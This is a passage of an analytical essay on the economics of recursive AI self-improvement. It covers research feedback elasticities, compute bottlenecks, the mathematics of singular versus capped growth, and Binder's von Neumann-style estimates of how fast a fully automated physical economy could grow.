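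The data can't settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. There were also no figures for research computing, so the paper assumes it was a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make research computing nine times training computing instead of a third of it.

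Eth and Davidson answer the objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But if the project uses the same algorithms to build larger frontier models, it can run no more experiments at the frontier than before. The dispute then depends on whether small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which is some evidence that they are. But the benefits of some ideas may appear only in large models, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats this as a crux of the whole debate.

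Even with strong complementarity, progress might accelerate for a long time before the bottleneck slows it. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, noted that how long depends on the strength of the complementarity, and knew of no good estimate.

### Is the loop self-sustaining today?

All of these calculations concern future AI that does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop as it is now. They ask whether AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would accelerate even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

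Their loop has three links. Research produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI contributes more research. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output for a 1% change in its input. If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, and progress accelerates.

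The first elasticity is the return to research, which they put at about 1. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of training algorithms triples every year. Staff numbers and computing power at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year, so research output and inputs have grown at about the same rate.

The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI tests, and treat each point as an equal proportional step. Across past models, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in training compute has gone with a gain of 6.5 points, so a doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points. They assume more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

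The third is how strongly research effort responds to capability. There is almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculate how large the response would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Moving up a point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more cumulative research if the return is 1. The next point will take longer unless the better AI raises research productivity by at least that much. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

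The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent, a program that can do programming tasks by itself. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI had no effect then, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff now report is real, each of the 16 points raised productivity by about 9%. A 15% gain per point would have raised it more than ninefold. With a 9% gain per point, the three elasticities multiply to about 0.6.

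Progress can be very fast even when the product is below 1, because the companies keep adding staff and chips. If they stopped, it would slow down.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points had raised productivity by 3% each and the last eight by 15% each, productivity would still have risen almost fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. They therefore describe the loop as strengthening but not yet self-sustaining, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

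Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that, in a similar model, acceleration just above the threshold starts so slowly that an observer could mistake it for ordinary progress.

The inputs are uncertain enough to change the conclusion. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it covers only human tasks, which are just part of research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

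The estimated return to research could instead be too low. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that the efficiency of the whole AI development process improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that algorithms have improved only about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models, which would raise the threshold to about 42% and 18% respectively.

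Gundlach's finding raises another problem for the model. If the best algorithms help only very large models, a project with a fixed amount of computing power will eventually run out of algorithms it can use. But researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected computing power to keep growing. A project limited to its existing chips would have a strong reason to look for improvements that work on small models.

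### Temporary and narrow acceleration

AI that helps with only part of the research can cause what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. As the second process needs less computing power, the whole system may seem to be entering runaway growth. But even if the second process eventually needs none, the first still uses as much as before, so overall efficiency can only double. Progress also stalls when an algorithm is near its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

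METR saw something similar when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, and compared the results with the cost of human improvements. The agents found good improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. These results come from a single run on one small problem, so they are weak evidence about frontier research, but they illustrate how extrapolating from an early burst could mislead.

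Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are necessary for the feedback loop. AI could become very good at writing and optimising code, where a computer can check the answer quickly, and remain mediocre at jobs for which good training data are scarce. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster with little effect on the economy.

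This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that world output could look ordinary until late in the process. But it also weakens his conclusion, because a project whose AI excels only at AI research doesn't necessarily gain power over anything else. Narrow progress could spread to other fields if, for instance, the AI discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples. The authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

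### Several loops at once

Besides speeding up software research, better AI can design better chips, and the income it earns can pay for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in each can raise productivity in the others, while higher output finances more research. In this model, growth becomes superexponential if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

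Two sectors can accelerate together even if each would fade alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Each sector has a feedback strength of 0.8, so each would fade if the other stood still. But if both improve by 1%, research in both speeds up by 1.1%, and the pair accelerates. For unequal sectors, the calculation uses the largest eigenvalue of the table of feedbacks, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, and the threshold is still 1.

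Davidson and colleagues simulated the effect of fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors. Their model, calibrated to recent AI trends, reached a singularity within six years. This is consistent with the estimate that today's loop is below the threshold, because today's AI does only part of the work. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if tasks are automated fast enough.

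Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops, though more likely to sustain acceleration, are slower because they involve building physical things.

Burtsev applies the same mathematics to AI projects instead of sectors. Each project gains partly from its own improvements and partly from those of others, through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. If two projects had the feedback strengths in the example above, their progress would accelerate if they learned from each other and fade if they didn't. If the leading project stopped sharing and its rivals did the same, its feedback could fall below the threshold. Secrecy would harm the leader much less if its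 own improvements were enough to keep it accelerating, or if it could still learn from rivals without sharing its own work.

### Where does the acceleration stop?

With a constant feedback strength above 1, the equation has no maximum growth rate. We can use it to determine whether growth is accelerating, but any stopping point has to come from something the constants leave out. Eth and Davidson agree that the return to software research can't stay above 1 forever. The return must be zero at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of hardware can do, since more research wouldn't help. Nobody knows how far away this limit is or how gradually the return would fall as software approaches it.

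If we knew the ceiling, we could estimate how fast growth could get before reaching it. The growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1), so with room for a thousandfold improvement, growth could become only about four times as fast as at the start if the feedback strength is 1.2, but a thousand times as fast if it is 2. A low ceiling can therefore prevent extreme growth rates even when the loop accelerates all the way up. These peak rates aren't growth caps, though, because a higher ceiling would raise them.

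Steady exponential growth looks unlikely in this model because it needs a feedback strength of exactly 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might produce it anyway, by restricting AI when progress seems too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Growth would then stay steady only while that policy continued.

Growth may also fail to accelerate for a technical reason. Jones's equation allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. He argues that the tools for dividing up research and recombining the results limit how many researchers can be useful at once. If those tools improve quickly, the usual results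 hold. If they improve too slowly, automating research raises the growth rate once and then leaves it steady, even if the historical return to research is above 1.

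## Can the rate keep rising if every round of improvement takes time?

The equations in the previous section assume that every small gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI company has to build a discovery into a new model before the discovery can help with further research, and a chip designer has to wait for a factory. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite at a finite date. Whether growth also has a maximum rate depends on how large the gain from each round can be.

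Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a simple model in 1985 in which each round of improvement is shorter than the last. AI does the research that doubles computing speed, and it runs on the computers it improves. In Ord's version, the first doubling takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the model's computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky's example with 18-month doublings works the same way.

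Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip.

| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Years needed, no shortest round | Years needed, shortest round of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
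| 20 | about 1 million | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

The two histories are identical for the first four doublings, so nobody could use data from that period to tell them apart. After that, the process with a shortest round doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at a continuous rate of 2.8 per year. It has reached 32 at year 4, when the other process becomes infinite.

The roboticist Hans Moravec improved the model in 1999 and 2003 by showing that speed doesn't have to grow exponentially from one generation of machines to the next. Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their total grows without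 limit, so speed never becomes infinite and instead settles into exponential growth, doubling about every 17 months.

### When can infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time?

Ord compares the improvement loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. Sound from the speaker crosses the room, enters the microphone and comes out of the speaker louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a continuous equation to describe the rise well. The steps in AI development may last months or years, so a continuous equation could give the wrong answer.

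*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* tracks how long each round takes (the generation time) and how much capability it adds. According to its theorem, growth is singular if and only if the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

If the durations add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total. Capability can therefore pass every finite level by some date only if the durations have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. These two conditions are also sufficient, because infinitely many rounds then finish by some date and their gains add up to infinity.

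Even extremely large gains can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. Ord gives an example in which the nth round takes 1/n of the time of the first, and each round multiplies the current level A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the next value has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. In his second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first and adds only 1/n to the level. After a million rounds, the level has risen by about 14. But the durations now have a finite sum and the gains still don't, so there is a singularity, which comes after about 101 years if the first round takes a year.

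If every round of improvement must last at least some minimum time, even a second, infinitely many rounds would take forever, which rules out singular growth. But singular growth is possible even when improvements come in separate steps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive one at a time after random waits, which get shorter on average as capability rises. In one of its illustrations, each improvement doubles capability, and the first takes an average of 4.5 months. Each later wait averages 76% of the one before, so the expected total for infinitely many improvements is about 19 months. The model has a singularity because it sets no minimum wait, so the waits can shrink toward zero.

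Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. In the power-law model, every feedback strength above 1 leads to a singularity, but if rounds have a shortest length, growth can accelerate forever without one. The continuous model also allows this in a narrow range of cases. If each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn from one another, capability grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord regards accelerating growth without a singularity as a minor possibility in the continuous model, but as the default once rounds take time.

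### Why a falling doubling time isn't enough

Generation time, the length of a round of improvement, determines whether growth is singular. Doubling time might seem simpler to measure, but it combines the length of a round with its gain, so you can't tell generation time from doubling time alone. For example, a round that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two.

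Suppose every round takes exactly a year. The first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. That is one doubling in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, so the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, and keeps approaching zero. Capability is still finite at the end of every year, because the doubling time halves only once a year. In Solomonoff's model, it halves with every doubling, which leads to a singularity. An observer who saw the doubling time falling might mistake the first kind of growth for the second.

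### The formula for the cap

Let T be the shortest possible round, in years, and let m be the largest factor by which one round can multiply capability. At most t/T rounds fit into t years, so capability can grow by a factor of at most

m^(t/T) = e^((ln m / T)·t)

The growth cap is therefore ln(m)/T. It limits average growth over many rounds, because capability may jump when a new model arrives and then stay flat until the next one.

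If a round takes at least three months and can at most double capability, the growth rate is capped at (ln 2)/0.25, or about 2.8 per year, which allows capability to grow sixteenfold each year. If a round takes at least a week and can raise capability by at most 2%, the cap is about 1.03 per year, which allows 2.8-fold growth each year. The weekly rounds are about thirteen times as fast, but their cap is lower because each round adds so little capability.

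Halving the length of the shortest round doubles the cap, while doubling it through the gain per round, m, would require squaring m, from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 100. A project whose rounds are already productive would therefore usually raise its maximum growth rate more by shortening them than by making them more productive.

The formula requires both limits. Suppose each round takes a month and capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. Capability would then grow about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second. It would never become infinite, but its growth rate would have no maximum.

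Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a delay to the standard research equation, so that better software supplies more AI researchers only after a fixed time D. Any delay above zero prevents a singularity. But if the return to research, r, is above 1, the number of times capability has doubled (its logarithm) eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With a delay of six months and their illustrative return of 1.386, both the number of doublings and the growth rate would double about every 13 months, and the growth rate would never level off.

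Burtsev derives a similar expression, ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement helps with further research and R compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, and the expression limits how quickly a small extra gain builds up on that scale. This limits how fast growth accelerates, but the growth rate itself can keep rising for as long as R stays above 1.

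One of Burtsev's scenarios shows that a delay may give little protection against sudden change. He places human-level AI halfway to a ceiling on capability and superintelligence 80% of the way there. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback but less than half a year with strong feedback, even though each improvement takes half a year to feed back into research. Earlier improvements that take effect during that half year can carry the system across the whole gap. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast.

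### How short could a round become?

The longest necessary step in current AI development is usually the training run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a run can take three months or more. They also give a simple calculation in which AI does all the research, the return to research stays at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appears. Under these assumptions, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. The field would then advance as much during a three-month training run as it does in two and a half years at today's pace. Unless projects shortened the runs, new models would rely on methods that were badly out of date by the time training finished.

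Projects can shorten training runs as algorithms become more efficient, though, or put them off by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, the further training that follows the long first run. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far these methods can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit overall progress. Three months therefore describes current practice, and it would be a mistake to use it in the formula as the shortest possible round.

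A harder limit comes from steps that must follow one another. Trammell points out that training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier results. More chips let a project run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or some other technical advance to finish a single experiment sooner. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a wide range of problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, also require steps done in sequence. These arguments support a minimum number of steps for a given calculation but not a minimum time, because engineers may find ways to carry out each step faster, or a different experiment that answers the same question in fewer steps.

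Rounds of hardware improvement take longer. A project may use AI to design a better chip quickly, but a factory still has to make it, and new manufacturing methods may require new machines. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Ord estimates that replacing the most advanced lithography machines takes decades at the human pace. A process that needs new factories also has to wait for factories to build more factories.

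Slow hardware doesn't stop software from improving quickly. If software performance can double every three months and chip performance every two years, and total computing performance is the product of the two, their continuous growth rates add up to about 3.1 per year. Once software can't improve further, the maximum falls to the 0.35 per year that chips can supply. So which loop's shortest round sets the maximum depends on how far each loop can improve by itself.

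I think the case that rounds have some minimum length is very strong, because it requires only that research can't be instantaneous, but the case for any particular minimum is weak. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning. Several years of reports would show whether rounds are getting shorter and whether that trend is slowing.

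### How much could one round gain?

A minimum time for each round of improvement would do little to limit growth if enough AI researchers could make any amount of progress in one round. Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, mainly argues that they couldn't, because the tools for dividing up research limit how many researchers are useful at once.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once. They must choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

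AI researchers might still divide work much better than humans do. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, and copies can share code and experiment records without training each other for years. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers a project can usefully employ. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI researchers think in much more varied ways than a human team does, although today's copies are much less varied.

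Trammell also describes an outcome between the two in the previous section, the usual acceleration and a single rise to a higher steady rate. If the tools for working in parallel improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology being researched, growth still explodes, though later. Only the steady-rate outcome behaves as if each round had a maximum proportional gain.

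Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. The experiment would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. He also lists ways to speed up research that don't depend on having more researchers, such as making each AI better at choosing experiments. So even if only a limited number of agents can usefully work at once, the gain per round could still rise.

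Tasks that only humans can do would provide a firmer limit for as long as they last. Tadepalli calculates the research capacity that a project could reach with unlimited computing power. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do, L is human labour and σ measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another, the maximum is

L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

for σ below 1, which means that the tasks are complements. With σ at 0.5, automating 90% of tasks allows at most a hundredfold increase over human labour alone, and automating 99% allows at most ten-thousandfold. For a given share, then, even infinite computing power would buy only a finite amount of research per round. But the limit rises sharply as AI takes over the remaining tasks, and it disappears when no human task is left.

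A ceiling on capability also limits the gain per round, though somewhat trivially. If software can improve only a thousandfold in total, no single round can improve it by more than that. With three-month rounds, the formula then caps the rate at about 28 per year, which is far too loose to be useful because one round at that rate would use up all the room for improvement.

A useful growth cap needs a long period in which each round brings large gains that don't keep getting larger. That would happen if the return to research were close to 1. But even if the return must eventually fall as software nears its physical limit, it may not stay near 1 on the way down. Growth might accelerate, peak and then slow without a steady maximum rate. Ord finds a constant proportional gain quite plausible, but he has no measurements that establish it. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument for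 a cap on AI itself.

### Do power and bandwidth set a limit?

Every computation uses energy, and a data centre can move only a limited amount of data between its chips each second. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to turn these facts into limits on self-improvement in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They look for an upper bound on the speed of improvement at each level of capability. If a system improving at that maximum speed would still take infinitely long to reach infinite capability, they can rule out a singularity without knowing the exact path of growth.

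One physical limit on computing is Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. Today's chips use far more energy per bit than this minimum, so they could become much more efficient before reaching it. The limit also applies only to the number of operations, and a better algorithm can get more useful work out of each one. It therefore limits capability only if algorithms can't keep getting more out of the same number of operations.

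Jafari and colleagues make that connection with a scaling law, in which the gain in capability depends on computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, each raised to a fixed power. They also assume that the system changes smoothly and that the law holds to within bounded factors. These are strong assumptions, because a new method could change how capability depends on those inputs. Even if the theorems follow from the assumptions, we may learn little from them about whether real AI development can run away.

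Their capability scale is also an awkward choice for a theory about whether capability could become infinite. It measures how close AI comes to the lowest possible error on a fixed set of tests, so it has a finite maximum. On some other scales, capability can become infinite too easily. Ord points out that the average time between a system's failures would become infinite once it stopped making mistakes on a set of tasks, even if it were still poor at everything else. Jafari and colleagues propose to test for runaway growth by estimating the percentage rise in the speed of improvement for each 1% rise in capability. They also treat scales that differ by an added constant as equivalent, but adding a constant changes this estimate. A rise from 1 to 2 is 100%, while the same rise on a scale that starts ten points higher, from 11 to 12, is only 9%.

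A fixed supply of power limits how much computing can happen at once, so it is closer to a level ceiling than to a growth cap. A supply that grows at a limited rate can hold back growth for longer. In Burtsev's illustration, physical computing capacity grows at 0.25 per year, and superintelligence needs a hundred times as much of it as human-level AI. If the world has eight times the capacity human-level AI needs when that AI arrives, software remains the slower part and the transition to superintelligence takes about 12 years. If the world has only twice what human-level AI needs, the transition takes about 16 years. Better algorithms could reduce the requirement, so the result depends heavily on the assumed hundredfold increase.

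### Would growth reach the cap before it ran out of room?

In the four-phase sequence that Ord considers plausible, growth is at its maximum rate only in the third phase, after rounds stop getting shorter and before capability levels off. That phase could be short or missing.

Suppose each round of improvement doubles capability. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The rounds reach that minimum after 24 doublings, which take a little over nine years and increase capability about 17-millionfold. Without the minimum, capability would become infinite at ten years, so the minimum starts to matter only about ten months before that singularity.

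If capability can improve a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, growth stays at its maximum rate for roughly six months. If capability can improve only a thousandfold, it reaches its ceiling after six and a half years. The last round before that still takes more than four months, so growth never gets near the maximum rate. A maximum rate has a lasting effect only if rounds reach their minimum length early or the ceiling is very high.

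A society might also be in serious trouble long before AI development reached the cap. Ord's warning about a constant tenfold speed-up applies even if the growth rate rises only once. If the efficiency of training algorithms now triples every year, as Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, ten times the pace would mean ten triplings a year, a 59,000-fold improvement. Safety research, discussion within companies and public understanding would probably not speed up as much. Each new model could also be so far ahead of the last that people would have no chance to learn from harm done by models of intermediate ability.

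Regulators could deliberately lower the maximum rate. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. A monthly limit would by definition be a growth cap, but regulators would have to agree on how to measure capability and be able to enforce the limit. A pause lengthens one round, but a project could undo much of the effect by saving up improvements and releasing them together afterwards.

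## How fast could a fully automated physical economy grow?

A software project might shorten its rounds of improvement to weeks, but it still runs on chips and power stations, which require mining, smelting, construction and shipping. This physical part of the loop is easier to measure because governments record what each industry needs for production. A model published in English in 1945 by the mathematician John von Neumann can be used to calculate a maximum growth rate from such records.

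### Machines that make machines

Imagine an economy with only two goods, machines and steel. Making one machine a year occupies one machine and uses one tonne of steel. Making a tonne of steel a year occupies another machine. Robots do all the work for free, nothing wears out, and the owners use all the output to build more machines.

An economy with 100 machines grows fastest when 50 make machines and 50 make steel. It then builds 50 machines a year, so it grows at a rate of 0.5 per year and doubles every 1.4 years. If 60 machines were assigned to making machines, the other 40 could supply enough steel for only 40 of them, and 20 would be idle.

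An economy with a million machines grows no faster in percentage terms than one with a hundred. Free steel would raise the growth rate only from 0.5 to 1.0 per year, because all the machines could then make machines. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The same reasoning works for hundreds of goods. Let x be the list of what each industry produces in a year. If all output goes back into production, then

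x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where A gives the materials that each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which the two sides balance with some output in every industry. The solution also gives the best proportions between industries, which in the example are one machine in steel for each machine in machine-making.

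This cap applies only to steady growth in an economy that does not trade or change its production methods. Better methods would raise it. A single industry can also grow faster than the cap for a while if it starts out too small relative to the rest of the economy.

### American industry without workers

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed tables that record what every industry buys from every other. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, combines the 2017 US tables with von Neumann's model. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes that robots and AI can do all the work in 398 industries and that no other technology improves.

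In this model, the economy has to use resources to build robots and computers. A humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock would replace about $260,000 of human labour a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that a server with eight AI chips could replace over a hundred workers. The plausible range around that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand.

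The table gives his growth rates per year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants used as they are now | Emergency use | Round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
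| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

"Emergency use" means running every plant day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with normal stops for maintenance and cooling. Round-the-clock use, a theoretical maximum, has no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

The fourth row gives the von Neumann growth rate with delays included. It is 0.59 per year in emergency use and 0.95 in round-the-clock use, which means doubling in 1.2 years and about nine months, respectively. The last row gives an attained rate rather than a cap. It comes from a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption today against more consumption later, and its doubling times are longer, at about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Binder offers it only as an illustration, since rivalry between firms or states could push saving much higher. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder,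 2026) gives a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

Even the slowest rate in the table, 0.23, is more than seven times the world economy's current growth rate, mainly because today's economy can't manufacture workers. Extra factories would stand empty, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

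The robot manufacturing and data centres that replace workers make up only about 2% of the fast-growing economy's output, while machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth in emergency use before delays falls from 0.79 to 0.46. This test covers only part of the uncertainty about computing, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on very cheap robots.

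Binder also ran the calculation for 18 OECD countries and found similar rates. He had to use coarser data with 45 industries, which lowered the US figure with free labour from 0.61 to 0.54. He left Ireland and the United Kingdom out of the median because their figures looked unreliable. The similar rates make it unlikely that some quirk of American industry produced the result. The check can't test whether factories could run without people, because it assumes they can in every country.

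### Construction, ores and electricity

Delays matter more in a fast economy because everything else grows while a half-finished factory produces nothing. Suppose that each new machine in the two-good economy takes a year to install. The machines entering service today come from last year's smaller economy, so the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = 0.5e^(−g)

which gives about 0.35 instead of 0.5. If machines became twenty times as productive, growth would rise only to about 1.75. Without the delay, it would rise to 10. This resembles the cap from a shortest round of improvement, where more output per round helps much less than shorter rounds.

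In Binder's full model, a one-year delay for buildings cuts growth in emergency use from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year delay to 0.49. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders don't need all the materials on the first day. Binder's main estimate assumes delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which seems reasonable for robot crews that work at night.

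Ores get worse as miners use up the best deposits. Average copper grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, so mines have to process much more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small industry and most of the metal is iron. Copper would become a more serious problem in an economy ten times as large, because ore grades would approach the level at which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

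Energy has a larger effect. Just building the factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Powering everything with nuclear plants at projected 2030 costs would cut the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.50, and solar panels with four hours of battery storage would cut it to 0.45. Both figures leave out construction delays, and four hours of storage wouldn't carry a solar grid through the night.

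The table's third row assumes a smaller rise in energy costs than this, so its headline doubling time of 1.2 years is too optimistic for an economy that has stopped using fossil fuels but still uses today's technology. Binder estimates that such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

### How long would the change take?

An economy can't grow at its von Neumann rate until it has the right mix of industries. Suppose the machines in the two-good economy can't switch jobs, and the economy starts with 90 machines in steel and 10 in machine-making. It can build only 10 machines a year at first. If all the new ones go into machine-making, that industry grows at a rate of 1.0, twice the long-run cap, but still takes 2.2 years to catch up with steel. By then the economy has 180 machines, whereas one that started with the right mix would have about 300.

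Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition in the United States using 71 industries. In Binder's model, a planner decides where to invest without letting total consumption fall. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, so he uses them as a rough measure of the size of the whole economy.

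Utilities take about four to five years to double with realistic delays and saving rates. If people save half of output and new capital takes half a year to become useful, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make factories and machines can't absorb the extra investment. Taking apart existing capital saves a few months at most, since much of it is housing or is still producing things people need.

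A much smaller investment could start the same process. In a simpler calculation, Binder assumes the existing economy supplies 13% of its output each year to a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output then doubles in about five years, or in about twelve if the economy supplies only 0.1%. Exponential growth makes up for most of the difference in starting size, but only if outsiders keep supplying the sector and the automated factories can reproduce themselves.

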